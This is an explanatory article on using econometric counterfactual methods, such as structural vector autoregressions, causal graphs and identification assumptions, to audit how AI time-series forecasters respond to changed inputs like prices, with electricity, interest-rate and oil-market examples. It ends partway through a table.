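# Time-series counterfactuals from econometrics as a way to audit AI forecasts

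## What does it mean to audit a forecast with a counterfactual?

A planner at an electricity company wants to know how a price rise would affect consumption. She gives a forecasting program two years of hourly prices and consumption and has it forecast next week's consumption twice, once with the prices the company expects to charge and once with prices 10 percent higher. If the second forecast is 3 percent lower, she takes the 3 percent to be the effect of the price rise. An audit checks that interpretation by changing an input, measuring how the forecast changes, and comparing the result with the effect the same change would have on real customers.

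Economists have used time-series data (records of the same quantities over time) to study what-if questions for decades, mostly about interest rates, taxes and oil. Their methods belong to econometrics, the statistics of economic data. AI forecasting programs are much newer. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (Bai, 2026) describes how people use these programs in planning. They enter the price schedule, dosing plan or machine setting they intend to apply, then enter a different one, and treat the difference between the two forecasts as the effect. The open question is whether econometric methods can audit this practice, and where those methods fail.

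A few terms make the question sharper. The AI system under audit is the forecaster: it takes past data, and sometimes assumed future inputs, and returns a forecast. An input series other than the one it forecasts, such as price or temperature, is a covariate. The difference between two forecasts by the same forecaster when one input changes is the model response. If $f(c, x)$ is the forecast from a history $c$ and an assumed future price path $x$, then raising the path by an amount $\delta$ gives the model response

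$$f(c, x + \delta) - f(c, x).$$

Subtracting one forecast from the other cancels any error they share, as Won (2026) points out in *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*. A forecaster that is 50 megawatts too high in both cases can still have exactly the right model response. An accurate forecast can also come with the wrong model response, which causes more trouble.

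### The program and the world

An auditor has much more control over a forecaster than over the system it forecasts. The forecaster is a program, so the auditor can run it repeatedly on the same history, change one number, and record the resulting forecast. Because the auditor sets the input, no hidden influence can have changed both the input and the forecast, so the change in input must have caused the change in forecast. Anyone with access to the program can therefore find out how the forecast changes by running it, without any economic theory.

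The world that the program forecasts happens only once. Next week's customers will face one set of prices, and nobody can rerun the week with another. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar et al., 2026) tests forecasters on simulators because real data contain a single realization of the inputs and the outcome, and trials that deliberately vary the inputs are usually infeasible. Whether a change in the forecast is right depends on how the world would respond, so running the forecaster again doesn't help answer that question.

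To score the model response, the auditor needs a reference effect, which is an independent value for the true effect. A simulator can supply one exactly because it can run twice from the same starting state with the same random draws. Won does this with simulated machinery and divides the size of the discrepancy by the size of the true effect, so a perfect model response scores 0 and a forecaster that predicts no change scores 1. However, the effect is exact only for the simulator, not for the real system. An experiment can supply a reference effect for the real system if someone can afford to run it and has permission. An econometric estimate needs only past records and assumptions, and it is only as reliable as those assumptions.

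Without any of these, the test quickly becomes weak. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (Hong, Hwang and Shankar, 2026) used real supermarket records for which the true price effects were unknown, so on those records it could check only the sign of the model's response, that is, whether forecast sales fall after a 10 percent price increase. A model can pass that check even if the size of its response is wrong by a factor of ten.

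### Seeing, setting and imagining otherwise

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining). The planner's trouble comes from using a tool for association to answer a question about intervention.

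The first level, seeing, is using an observation to infer something else. Applied to the future, it gives a conditional forecast, which is the most likely outcome given that we see a variable follow some path, whatever caused the path. The second level, setting, is working out what happens when somebody fixes a variable from outside, an intervention Pearl writes as $do(X = x)$. The interventional effect is the change in the outcome that setting the variable to a new value would cause in the world. The third level, imagining otherwise, is about one past episode. A counterfactual, in the strict sense, is what would have happened in that episode had one thing been different and the same chance events occurred. In ordinary speech, "counterfactual" also covers the second level, which includes the planner's question about next week.

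*Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models* (Balke and Pearl, 2013, first presented at a conference in 1995) works through a small coffee market in which the three levels give three different numbers. On average the price is 5 dollars and people buy 10 units. A higher price cuts purchases, and strong demand pushes the price up.

| Level | Question | Expected coffee demand |
|---|---|---|
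| Seeing, $E[Y \mid X = 7]$ | How much do people buy when the price turns out to be 7 dollars? | 9.66 |
| Setting, $E[Y \mid do(X = 7)]$ | How much would they buy if a price control fixed it at 7 dollars? | 6.40 |
| Imagining otherwise | Tea demand is 4 units today. How much coffee would people be buying had the price been 7 dollars? | 5.13 |

A coffee price of 7 dollars that arises by itself is a sign of strong demand, so purchases stay close to normal in the first row. The same price set by a price control is not. The last row also uses today's tea demand, which is 4 units. Tea demand averages 8 units in this market and rises with the price of coffee, so today's lower demand suggests that coffee is cheap and, in turn, that underlying demand for coffee is weak. The calculation keeps that underlying demand the same and changes only the price.

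Economists face the difference between the first two rows whenever they forecast under an assumed policy. *Structural Scenario Analysis with SVARs* (Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez, 2018) forecasts US output and inflation on the assumption that the central bank's policy rate falls to 1 percent and stays there for two years. The conditional forecast puts both below a forecast with no assumption about the rate, because the central bank mostly cuts rates when the economy is weak. If the bank's own policy decisions are assumed to drive the rate down, both come out above the forecast with no rate assumption. The assumed interest rates are the same in both exercises, but only the second requires causal assumptions, which the paper adds in a model called a structural vector autoregression.

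Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer (2026), in *Conditional projection methods for large-scale Bayesian VARs*, prove for a model of this family that the plain conditional forecast is the same however one divides the model's forecast errors among economic causes. The forecast therefore cannot help anyone choose between causal explanations. That choice matters a good deal in their own application, an oil price path after the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz. With the causes left open, the model attributes the path to an oil shock together with a demand boom. When they attribute it to a supply disruption alone, inflation is higher and growth is slower.

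Pearl argues that a model good enough for counterfactuals can also be used to work out the results of interventions and observations, but that no amount of passive observation yields the result of an intervention. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) cites the formal version, the causal hierarchy theorem: two models that agree on everything at a lower level of the hierarchy do not, in general, agree at a higher one. Pearl's example of a question that sales data alone cannot answer is also the planner's question: what happens if we double the price? Customers may react differently from the way they reacted to earlier price rises, unless the seller reproduces the market conditions of those rises.

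### A better forecast with the wrong effect

A model of an electricity market, simple enough to solve by hand, illustrates the problem. Let $X$ be the price and $Y$ the consumption, both measured as deviations from their usual levels. Let $u$ and $v$ be independent random influences with mean zero and variance 1. We can think of $u$ as hot weather, which raises both the price and, directly, consumption, and of $v$ as the cost of fuel, which affects only the price.

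$$X = u + v, \qquad Y = -0.5X + u$$

The interventional effect is there in the second equation. Set the price one unit higher and consumption falls by half a unit.

Suppose a forecaster predicts $Y$ from $X$, using records from this market. When the price is high, on average half of the excess is due to $u$, so the best guess of $u$ is $0.5X$. Substituting this into the second equation gives a forecast of $-0.5X + 0.5X = 0$, whatever the price. The usual regression formula gives the same result, since the covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is $-0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 0$, which makes the slope 0. The forecast error is therefore $Y$ itself, which equals $0.5u - 0.5v$ and has variance $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$.

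A rival forecaster uses the true effect and predicts $-0.5X$. Its error is $u$, which has variance 1. On past data, that is twice the error variance of the forecaster that assumes no effect.

| Forecaster | Model response to a one-unit price rise | Error variance when the market sets the price | Error variance when the planner sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Slope −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1 |

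The last column assumes that the planner starts choosing prices without regard to the weather, over the same range as before. The ranking then reverses, because a high price no longer indicates a hot day. She would learn this only after she had relied on the wrong forecast and raised the price by two units, expecting no drop in consumption but getting a drop of one unit.

We can also use the same model at the third level. Suppose that on some past day the price was 2 and consumption was 0.5. The second equation then gives $u = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$ for that day. Had the price been 1 that day, with the same weather, consumption would have been $-0.5 + 1.5 = 1$. If we know nothing else about a day, seeing a price of 1 leads to a consumption forecast of 0, while setting the price to 1 gives an expected consumption of −0.5.

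The forecaster with slope 0 works properly as a forecaster. It uses a real regularity, and a longer record would only make the 0 more precise. Hong and colleagues use a similar linear example for retail and reach the same conclusion about extra data, but in their example the error goes the other way. Their retailer discounts more deeply when it expects strong demand, so low prices coincide with high sales both because discounts attract buyers and because demand is already strong. The fitted slope therefore exaggerates how much a price increase would reduce sales. In the electricity market, the hidden influence masks the effect of price instead. An auditor who knows only that there is some hidden influence cannot tell which way to correct the slope.

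Balke and Pearl describe the same problem in economic policy. A government changes taxes in response to economic indicators and political pressure, so past tax rates reflect both. Those factors don't determine a new tax rate that is being considered as an option. An analyst who looks up what usually happened at a given tax rate therefore mixes the effects of the tax with the circumstances that led to it.

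### What the auditor would have to know

In the electricity market, $u$ is a confounder, a variable that influences both the input being changed and the outcome. A causal graph is a diagram of which variables directly influence which. Here it has arrows from $u$ to both price and consumption, from $v$ to price, and from price to consumption. Confounding is no longer a problem if the planner records the weather and the forecaster uses it properly. The best forecast given both $X$ and $u$ is $-0.5X + u$, which is more accurate than either rival and has the right effect of price. Pearl's general method is to predict the outcome at the chosen price separately for each value of the confounder, then average the predictions, weighting each by how often that value occurs.

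The recipe works only for the right variables, and correlations don't show which ones. Suppose the planner records the hours that customers run their air conditioners. That series also moves with consumption and price, but price partly causes it, because customers switch the machines off when power gets expensive. Holding it fixed while raising the price would remove part of the effect she wants to measure. The graph shows which covariates to hold fixed in a what-if question and which to allow to change. Bai, for instance, keeps the confounder's future path unchanged when shifting the control variable, and can justify this because the confounder in that test system affects the control but is never affected by it.

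If nobody records $u$, we cannot determine the effect of price from the data alone. A second market could have no confounder and no effect of price on consumption, with $X$ and $Y$ independent and their variances equal to 2 and 0.5. If all the chance influences are normally distributed, no amount of data on price and consumption can distinguish this market from the first, where the effect is −0.5. Econometricians call an effect identified when the data and the stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. The effect of price is not identified here because data on price and consumption alone are consistent with both −0.5 and 0.

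Identification does not guarantee a correct answer, because the assumptions behind it may be false. If the planner assumed that nothing influences both price and consumption, the data would allow only one value, 0, which would be wrong in the first market. The data will not always expose a bad assumption. Pearl notes that in a three-variable graph where a cause affects an outcome and a confounder affects both, the assumptions have no testable implications, so the estimate rests entirely on them. Counterfactuals about a single past episode require even more: a fully specified causal model, including its mechanisms, according to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025). The calculation for the day with price 2 needed the exact second equation, and an average effect from an experiment would not have been enough to recover that day's weather.

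### Time-series foundation models

Time-series foundation models are the reason for this audit. Older forecasting methods fit a new model to each dataset. A foundation model is trained beforehand on a large and varied collection of series, and then forecasts a new series from that series' own history without re-estimating its parameters. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines this use as zero-shot forecasting. Most such models still take in only one series, according to *t0* (2026), a report on a model that takes in more. The audit concerns the models that accept covariates such as price, since a model without a price input cannot respond to price.

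Two prominent examples are Chronos-2, from Amazon, and TimesFM-3, from Google. They take as input the history of the target series, the history of any covariates, and, for some covariates, future values. *CITRAS-FM* (2026) classifies these future values as fixed in advance, like a holiday, planned, like a promotion, or themselves forecasts, like tomorrow's temperature. For each future step, the models output a range of quantiles, which are levels that the outcome should stay below with given probabilities. Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) report in *Chronos-2* that their model has 120 million parameters and can use up to 8,192 past time steps to forecast up to 1,024 future ones. TimesFM-3 has 330 million parameters, and Jain and Sen (2026) report in *TimesFM-3* that it was trained on more than a trillion time points, some real and some synthetic.

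The training goal matters most for an audit. Training rewards these models for predicting the values that followed in the data, which in the electricity market leads to a slope of 0. Some of Chronos-2's synthetic training series come from randomly drawn causal graphs, so its training data contain causal structure, but the task on those series is still to forecast what came next. Bai finds that none of four covariate-aware models, including Chronos-2 and the earlier TimesFM-2.5, was trained on interventional data. Bai also proves that the model response of an ideal predictor of observed data equals the interventional effect plus a confounding term, which vanishes if the variables the predictor uses account for all the confounding. In the electricity market, the effect is −0.5 and the confounding term is +0.5, so the model response is 0. Experiments are needed to show how closely actual forecasters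 follow the ideal one.

Their developers present them as planning tools. Ansari and colleagues altered the promotion schedule in a retail example, and the sales forecast dropped to its baseline without promotions and rose with heavy ones. After a similar exercise with customer numbers, they describe Chronos-2 as "a forecaster and a simulator for strategic planning". Jain and Sen illustrate TimesFM-3 with an ice cream seller whose forecast jumps by about 20 percent on each day with a planned promotion. That may be an excellent forecast, but if the seller has always promoted on hot weekends, part of the 20 percent is due to the weather. The figure then holds for a promotion on another hot weekend but overstates the gain from moving one to a wet Tuesday, unless the model also receives temperature data and uses it properly.

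### Two answers to the planner

Econometric methods can arguably help audit such a forecaster. Measuring the model response requires no causal knowledge, and this alone can expose a forecaster that ignores price or responds to it in the wrong direction. To compare that response with the real world, the auditor can use econometrics to estimate a reference effect from past records. The auditor must write down the assumptions behind that estimate, so others can challenge them.

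The other answer is that the methods can't be used when the causal structure is unknown. Pearl describes causal inference as a procedure that takes in assumptions, a question and data. For some combinations of these, the correct output is that the effect is not identifiable, and the procedure cannot start without the assumptions. Foundation models appeal to companies because they can be applied to thousands of series that nobody has studied, and most of those series have no causal graph.

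The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because the first is most convincing as a claim about the program and the second is entirely about the world. They still disagree about how much causal knowledge auditors need before they can meaningfully judge the model response. Even in the small electricity market, that knowledge can be partial. A planner who knows that the weather affects both price and consumption, but has no record of it, has good reason to distrust a model response of 0 but does not know enough to replace it with −0.5.

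## How does structural econometrics answer a what-if question?

To find a better number than the model response of 0, the electricity planner could use a method from economics and add assumptions about what causes a forecasting model's errors. Economists usually start with a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several series jointly from their recent past. Adding these assumptions turns it into a structural VAR.

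### From forecast errors to causes

Let $z_t$ be the list of all the series at time $t$, in this case the price $X_t$ and consumption $Y_t$. A VAR has the form

$$z_t = a + B_1 z_{t-1} + \dots + B_p z_{t-p} + e_t.$$

Here $a$ is a list of constants, $p$ is the number of past periods the model uses, and each matrix $B_j$ holds the weights on the values from $j$ periods ago. The forecast error $e_t$ is $z_t$ minus the model's prediction of it from past values. Ordinary regression on past records estimates the constants, the weights and $\Sigma$, the matrix of variances and covariances of the forecast errors.

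The electricity market has had no memory so far, so we need to give it some. Suppose half of any deviation in price or consumption carries over to the next day. A high price also lowers the next day's consumption, because some customers notice it late:

$$X_t = 0.5X_{t-1} + e^X_t, \qquad Y_t = 0.5Y_{t-1} - 0.2X_{t-1} + e^Y_t$$

The forecast errors follow the old equations, $e^X = u + v$ and $e^Y = -0.5e^X + u$, where $u$ is still the weather and $v$ the cost of fuel.

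If the price is 1 unit above the forecast, the cause could be the weather, fuel or both. Cinquini, Beretta and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Causal Inference over Time*, point out that a VAR's errors are correlated across series and act as hidden confounders, so the plain model has no causal interpretation. In the electricity market the two errors happen to be uncorrelated, but each still mixes both causes.

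A structural VAR separates the causes by writing the forecast errors as

$$e_t = S\varepsilon_t, \qquad \Sigma = SS'.$$

The entries of $\varepsilon_t$ are the structural shocks, causes that are independent of one another and scaled to have variance 1. Each column of $S$ gives the immediate effect of one shock on every series, and $S'$ is $S$ with its rows and columns swapped. The structural shocks in the electricity market are $u$ and $v$.

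With $S$ in hand, we can follow one shock through time. Its impulse response is the path of each series after that single shock. Define matrices $\Phi_k$ by

$$\Phi_0 = I, \qquad \Phi_k = B_1\Phi_{k-1} + \dots + B_p\Phi_{k-p},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and terms with a negative index count as zero. The effects after $k$ periods are then the columns of $\Phi_k S$. A fuel-cost shock that raises the price by 1 leaves it higher by 1, 0.5 and 0.25 on the first three days. Consumption changes by −0.5, −0.45 and −0.325. The −0.45 is half of the first day's −0.5, plus the late reaction of −0.2.

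The planner, however, wants to raise the price and keep it there. Half of each day's increase carries over to the next, so holding the price 1 unit higher takes a shock of 1 on the first day and 0.5 on every day after that. Adding up the responses to these shocks gives consumption changes of −0.5, −0.7 and −0.8 on the first three days, and the change approaches −0.9 over time. A shock of 1 every day is a different policy, and would drive the price increase towards 2 units. Cinquini and colleagues call this an additive intervention. Their forcing intervention pulls a variable towards a target value, and becomes $do(X = x)$ as the pull grows without limit. The third-day effect on consumption is −0.325 after a single shock of 1 but −0.8 when the price is held 1 unit higher, so an auditor has to match the type of intervention before comparing a model's response with an impulse response.

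The same arithmetic also answers questions about the past. *On Counterfactual Interventions in Vector Autoregressive Models* (Butler, Iloska and Djurić, 2024) computes counterfactuals in the strict sense, by changing one value in a recorded history and keeping all the random influences as they were. Because the model is linear, those influences cancel when we subtract the actual history from the altered one, so we only need to trace the change. Suppose fuel costs pushed the price up by 2 on a Monday. Without that shock, Monday's price would have been 2 lower and consumption 1 higher, and Tuesday's consumption would have been 0.9 higher.

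### One record, many markets

All of these effects rest on knowing that a unit of price lowers same-day consumption by half a unit. To see what happens without that knowledge, write $X$ and $Y$ for the two forecast errors and leave the coefficients open:

$$Y = -bX + u, \qquad X = cu + v$$

The records supply three numbers: $\text{Var}(X) = 2$, $\text{Var}(Y) = 0.5$ and a covariance of 0. There are four unknowns: $b$, $c$ and the variances of $u$ and $v$. Working out the variances and covariance from the two equations gives

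$$c^2\,\text{Var}(u) + \text{Var}(v) = 2, \qquad c\,\text{Var}(u) = 2b, \qquad \text{Var}(u) = 0.5 + 2b^2.$$

We can choose any value of $b$ and solve for the rest. The table below shows three of the solutions. Its last two columns are for a day when the price was 2 above forecast and consumption was 0.5 above.

| $b$ | $c$ | Var($u$) | Var($v$) | Effect of a one-unit fuel-cost shock on consumption, same day and next day | Part of that day's price due to weather | Part due to fuel |
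|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0, then −0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5, then −0.45 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.4 | −1, then −0.7 | 2 | 0 |

All three markets fit the records exactly and produce identical forecasts, since the forecasts depend only on the constants, the weights and $\Sigma$. But the effect of price differs between them, and so does the cause of the high price on that day, which was entirely due to fuel in the first market and entirely due to weather in the third.

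The same problem exists in every structural VAR. If a matrix $Q$ rotates the shocks, so that $QQ' = I$, then $SQ$ fits as well as $S$ because $SQQ'S' = SS' = \Sigma$. Econometricians call such models observationally equivalent. In the electricity market, the tangent of the rotation angle is $2b$, so the angle is 0 degrees in the first row, 45 in the second and about 63 in the third. With $n$ series, $\Sigma$ leaves $n(n-1)/2$ numbers undetermined, so two series need one further assumption and eight need 28. Shocks that are not normally distributed, or whose variance changes over time, can supply some of the missing information. Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer list methods that use these features.

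### Choosing among the markets

The oldest type of assumption is about timing. If a series cannot respond to a shock within the same period, the corresponding entry of $S$ is zero. Ordering the series so that each responds immediately only to its own shock and the shocks of the series before it in the order gives exactly the number of zeros needed. The planner could assume that the weather does not affect the price on the same day ($c = 0$), or that the price does not affect consumption on the same day ($b = 0$). Either assumption leads to the first row of the table. If she tries both orders as a check, both give the same result, that price has no same-day effect, and both are wrong if the true market is the second one.

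Timing assumptions are more convincing when market rules enforce them. One example is *Power Play* (Ravazzolo, Rossini and Viselli, 2026), which studies daily wholesale electricity prices in Germany and Italy from January 2021 to September 2025. For each country, it models eight series: the electricity price, forecasts of demand, wind and solar output, and the prices of oil, gas, coal and carbon permits. The auction for a given day's electricity takes place the day before, so a surprise in the gas price at the close of the delivery day comes too late to affect that day's electricity price. The model uses forecasts instead of actual values for demand, wind and solar output because bidders have only the forecasts at the time of the auction.

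Ravazzolo and colleagues estimate that an unexpected increase in wind or solar output lowers electricity prices immediately, but the effect fades fairly quickly. They find that gas-price shocks matter more at longer horizons and account for a large share of the 2022 price surge. After the crisis, Italian prices remain strongly exposed to gas, while wind and shocks specific to the electricity market become more important in Germany. They also try putting fuel prices first in the ordering, since bidders may anticipate the next day's gas price, and their main findings hold. The auction timetable is a better reason to believe their results than this check, because the check covers only one alternative ordering and two orderings can agree on a wrong answer, as in the planner's example.

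With sign restrictions, the planner assumes less, perhaps only that a higher price does not raise consumption and that hot weather does not lower the price. These assumptions rule out negative values of $b$ but leave all three rows of the table. Researchers who want a single estimate from such a range usually average over it, using a probability distribution that they choose beforehand. As Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer explain, the data never change how that distribution weights structures that fit equally well. An average of $b = 0.5$ might therefore reflect only the distribution the planner chose. Researchers often narrow the range with outside limits on the size of an effect, or with narrative restrictions, which require the model to agree with the known causes of particular historical events.

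A long-run restriction is an assumption that a shock has no lasting effect on some series. The planner could assume that a hot day only shifts consumption between days, leaving the total over time unchanged. Together with the estimated weights, this gives a single answer, $b = 0.625$. If the second market is the true one, however, a one-unit weather shock raises total consumption by 0.2, so the assumption is nearly right but the estimate is 25 percent too large.

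The remaining method adds data on an instrument, which is a variable that moves the input, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects the outcome only through that input. A breakdown at a foreign gas field could qualify if it raises the electricity price and has nothing to do with local weather. If $Z$ is the instrument, the ratio $\text{Cov}(Z,Y)/\text{Cov}(Z,X)$ equals $-b$, which is −0.5 in the second market and −1 in the third, so the extra series distinguishes markets that the original two series could not.

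*Gas supply shocks, uncertainty and price setting* (2025) uses an instrument and a daily VAR covering January 2004 to July 2025 to identify supply shocks in the European gas price. The shocks raise gas prices persistently, while the responses of electricity demand and financial markets are small and statistically insignificant. A demand shock should have moved those series, so the results make contamination by demand less likely but can't exclude it.

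### Zero interest rates and two inflation forecasts

In monetary policy, the choice of structure can change the sign of the estimated effect on inflation. *Structural Scenario Analysis and Stress Testing with Vector Autoregressions* (Antolín-Díaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez, 2017), an earlier version of the interest-rate study discussed above, uses quarterly US data from 1955 to 2015 on output growth, inflation and the Federal Reserve's policy rate. It estimates what happens to output and inflation if the rate stays at zero for two years (three, according to its discussion of the result). The conditional forecast puts inflation about half a percentage point below a baseline forecast that makes no assumption about the rate. If monetary policy shocks cause the same rate path, inflation and output are both slightly above the baseline.

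A monetary policy shock is a change in the interest rate that goes beyond the central bank's usual reaction to the economy. Most unexpected rate movements have other causes. In the estimated model, their main source beyond a one-year horizon is shocks to aggregate demand (total spending in the economy), because the Federal Reserve responds to them. A path of zero rates, like the 1 percent path described earlier, is therefore mainly a sign of weak demand and low inflation. The second calculation leaves demand and supply shocks at their usual distribution, so the low rate stimulates the economy without also being a sign that the economy is weak.

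The electricity market works the same way. Suppose the second market is the true one and the price is 1 above forecast. Weather and fuel most likely contributed half each, so expected consumption is 0. If fuel costs alone caused the rise, expected consumption is −0.5, the same as the effect of setting the price. If the weather alone caused it, expected consumption is +0.5. The conditional forecast of 0 lies between these two values because it averages over the possible causes.

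In the 2020 revision of the study, Antolin-Diaz and colleagues also construct the third kind of forecast for interest rates. They keep the policy shocks at their usual distribution and assume that other shocks bring the policy rate to 1 percent. Output and inflation are then even lower than in the conditional forecast, which allowed for some deliberate easing.

Both answers about zero rates are correct because they answer different questions. An investor who hears a credible but unexplained report that rates will stay at zero should use the conditional forecast. A central banker deciding whether to keep them there needs the second calculation. The Federal Reserve faced this ambiguity in September 2012, when it announced that rates would probably stay very low until mid-2015. According to the minutes, this reflected an intention to support the recovery, not an expectation of a weak economy.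 An auditor who enters a zero-rate path into an AI forecaster and gets lower inflation has therefore not found a forecasting error.

How much of the second answer comes from the data? Antolín-Díaz and colleagues identify the shocks with the following assumptions about their direction.

| Shock | Output | Inflation | Policy rate | Lasting effect on the level of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter monetary policy | Falls | Falls | Rises | None |
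| Weaker aggregate demand | Falls | Falls | Falls | None |
| Worse aggregate supply | Falls | Rises | Rises | Allowed |

They also require a tightening shock to be the overwhelming cause of the unexpected rate movement at the end of 1979. The first row includes the assumption that monetary tightening lowers inflation at first, and in a linear model easing must then raise it. The initial direction of the policy effect is therefore assumed, while the data help determine its size and how it develops. The fall in inflation in the conditional forecast, by contrast, follows from the correlations alone.

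The contrast is larger when rates rise. In another exercise, the policy rate increases by half a percentage point each quarter until it reaches 5.25 percent. The conditional forecast shows a boom with rapidly rising inflation. When policy shocks drive the increase, growth slows and inflation ends below 1 percent. The uncertainty bands are also wider in the second case, because the researchers are unsure both which permitted structure is right and what the future shocks will be.

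The cause also matters outside monetary policy. The same paper models a recession in which unemployment rises to 7.4 percent. Bank profits fall far more if a financial shock drives the recession than if other shocks produce exactly the same path of output and unemployment.

### Three ways for oil to become expensive

Energy economists face this problem when they ask what a higher oil price does to the economy. In 2009, Lutz Kilian proposed a model that splits oil price movements by cause. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes it as a monthly VAR with 24 lags, covering 1973 to 2007. Its three series are the percentage change in world oil production, an index of global economic activity based on shipping rates, and the inflation-adjusted oil price. Kilian puts them in that order, so in the model production cannot respond to a demand shock within the same month.

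The ordering yields three shocks. A supply shock is an unexpected change in production. An aggregate demand shock comes from the world economy, such as a boom that raises demand for all industrial commodities. An oil-specific demand shock covers the rest, including purchases by buyers who fear a future shortage. In this model, supply disruptions cause small, short-lived price increases, while both types of demand shock cause large and persistent ones. If a global boom raises the oil price, economic growth is strong at first, whereas an increase caused by a supply disruption or precautionary buying brings inflation and weak growth without the initial strong growth. A question about how expensive oil affects growth therefore has to specify what raised the price.

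Christiane Baumeister and Kilian applied this kind of model to forecasting in 2014. As Antolín-Díaz and colleagues describe the 2014 method, the forecaster chooses the size of a hypothetical shock, such as a loss of supply, adds it to an oil-market model and traces the effect on the price. Since nobody observes structural shocks directly, a forecaster who wants a particular price path has to keep adjusting the shock until the path fits. The newer method starts from the price path and calculates the shocks needed to produce it.

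Methods of this older type often set every other future shock to zero, as if the forecaster knew that nothing else would happen. This can make a scenario look much safer than it is. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues find that, in their 1 percent interest-rate scenario, the probability of negative average growth in the third year is 0.4 percent when both the rate path and the other shocks are fixed. Restoring ordinary uncertainty raises it to 26 percent.

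Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer apply this approach to the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz, using 37 US series and ten structural shocks identified with sign restrictions and instruments. They forecast higher inflation and slower growth when a supply disruption alone drives the oil price than when the causes are left open. Producing the whole price path with that one shock requires an initial shock of about six standard deviations, far outside ordinary experience. Even then, their median growth forecast remains positive.

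### How quickly can oil producers respond?

Kilian's conclusion that demand matters more than supply became the consensus, and then Baumeister and the economist James Hamilton challenged it. Their 2019 paper, *Structural Interpretation of Vector Autoregressions with Incomplete Identification*, replaces firm identifying assumptions with probability distributions that express doubt about them. Using this method, they find that supply disruptions contributed more to past oil price movements than earlier studies estimated. They also find that supply shocks reduce global economic activity after a considerable delay, but oil demand shocks do not.

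Much of the disagreement comes down to one number, the one-month price elasticity of supply. This is the percentage by which producers raise output within a month when stronger demand raises the price by 1 percent. A simple oil market with invented figures shows why it matters so much. Suppose monthly forecast errors have a standard deviation of 6 percent for the price and 1.5 percent for production, and are uncorrelated. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two errors, with $\alpha$ the supply elasticity and $\beta$ the size of the demand elasticity:

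$$q = \alpha p + s, \qquad q = -\beta p + d$$

The supply shock $s$ and the demand shock $d$ are independent, so $\alpha\beta$ must equal $1.5^2/6^2 = 0.0625$. Choosing the supply elasticity then determines everything else.

| Supply elasticity $\alpha$ | Demand elasticity $-\beta$ | Share of price variance due to supply shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0258 | −2.4 | 1% |
| 0.15 | −0.42 | 26% |

Both rows fit the invented data equally well. The first value, 0.0258, is an upper bound that Kilian and Daniel Murphy proposed in 2012 and many later studies adopted. The second is a value that Baumeister and Hamilton consider plausible.

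Kilian (2019), in *Facts and Fiction in Oil Market Modeling*, argues that a supply elasticity of 0.15 is too high. It would mean that a 10 percent price increase raises world oil production by 1.5 percent within a month. He argues that producers can announce an expansion that quickly but can rarely deliver one, because geology largely determines the flow from an existing well. He also cites work by Ana María Herrera and Sandeep Rangaraju, who put a tight bound on the supply elasticity in Baumeister and Hamilton's own model and found that supply shocks became no more important than in the older models. Kilian is a party to the dispute, but that result does identify the supply elasticity as the point of disagreement.

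Kilian reports a serious objection from Baumeister and Hamilton, that the older three-variable models imply an implausibly large response of demand to price. The first row of the table has the same problem, with buyers cutting purchases by 24 percent in a month when the price rises by 10 percent. Kilian replies that this calculation assumes the world consumes all the oil it produces each month, when companies and governments store some of it. He reports a demand elasticity of about −0.20 when the model includes oil inventories and uses updated data, compared with −0.35 in Baumeister and Hamilton's study.

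Baumeister and Hamilton also object that a strict bound treats a value just below the limit as reasonable and one just above it as impossible. Kilian accepts that this is crude but doubts that it affects the results much. The bound depends partly on how one interprets a fall in oil production in the United Arab Emirates in 1990. Baumeister and Hamilton attribute the fall to the threat of an Iraqi invasion, but Kilian replies that the decision to cut output came before the speech they cite as the threat.

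The argument from geology is good evidence that the supply elasticity is low, though it is weaker for producers that deliberately keep spare capacity. More data on prices and production would not settle the question on their own, just as they could not settle the planner's, because a higher elasticity combined with different shocks would fit the data equally well. Other evidence is needed, such as studies of individual wells or of how producers reacted to particular events.

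Researchers still use the bound. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) sets it at 0.0258 in its oil-market model and adds narrative restrictions. One of these requires aggregate demand to be the least important cause of the unexpected oil price movement in August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait.

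## What does changing a forecaster's inputs reveal?

The planner can find out exactly how her forecaster responds to price, even if she never learns which of the three markets in the last section she faces. She does this by setting the price path herself and rerunning the forecaster, which doesn't require a causal graph of the market.

### Two runs and a subtraction

The procedure is short:

1. Fix the history that the forecaster receives.
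2. Run the forecaster on two future price paths that differ only by the change under study.
3. Subtract one forecast from the other, date by date.
4. Repeat with changes of other sizes, on other dates and after other histories.

A forecaster that draws random numbers should get the same draws in both runs, or some of the difference will be noise.

The simplest change is a pulse, which raises the price by one unit for one day and then returns it to its original path. Take a forecaster that computes consumption $y_t$ from the price $x_t$, both measured as deviations from their usual levels, as

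$$y_t = 0.6y_{t-1} - 0.5x_t.$$

The pulse lowers the first day's forecast by 0.5. On the second day the price is back to normal, but 60 percent of the drop carries over each day, so the forecast is 0.30 lower on the second day and 0.18 lower on the third. Another forecaster, which has no memory and computes $y_t = -0.5x_t$, has a forecast that is 0.5 lower on the first day and unchanged after that.

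The two forecasters look identical on the first day but differ after that. The table below also shows what happens if the price stays up, along with the true effects in the last section's market, assuming a one-unit price increase lowers same-day consumption by 0.5.

| | Price one unit higher on day 1 only | Price one unit higher every day |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster with memory | −0.5, −0.30, −0.18 | −0.5, −0.80, −0.98 |
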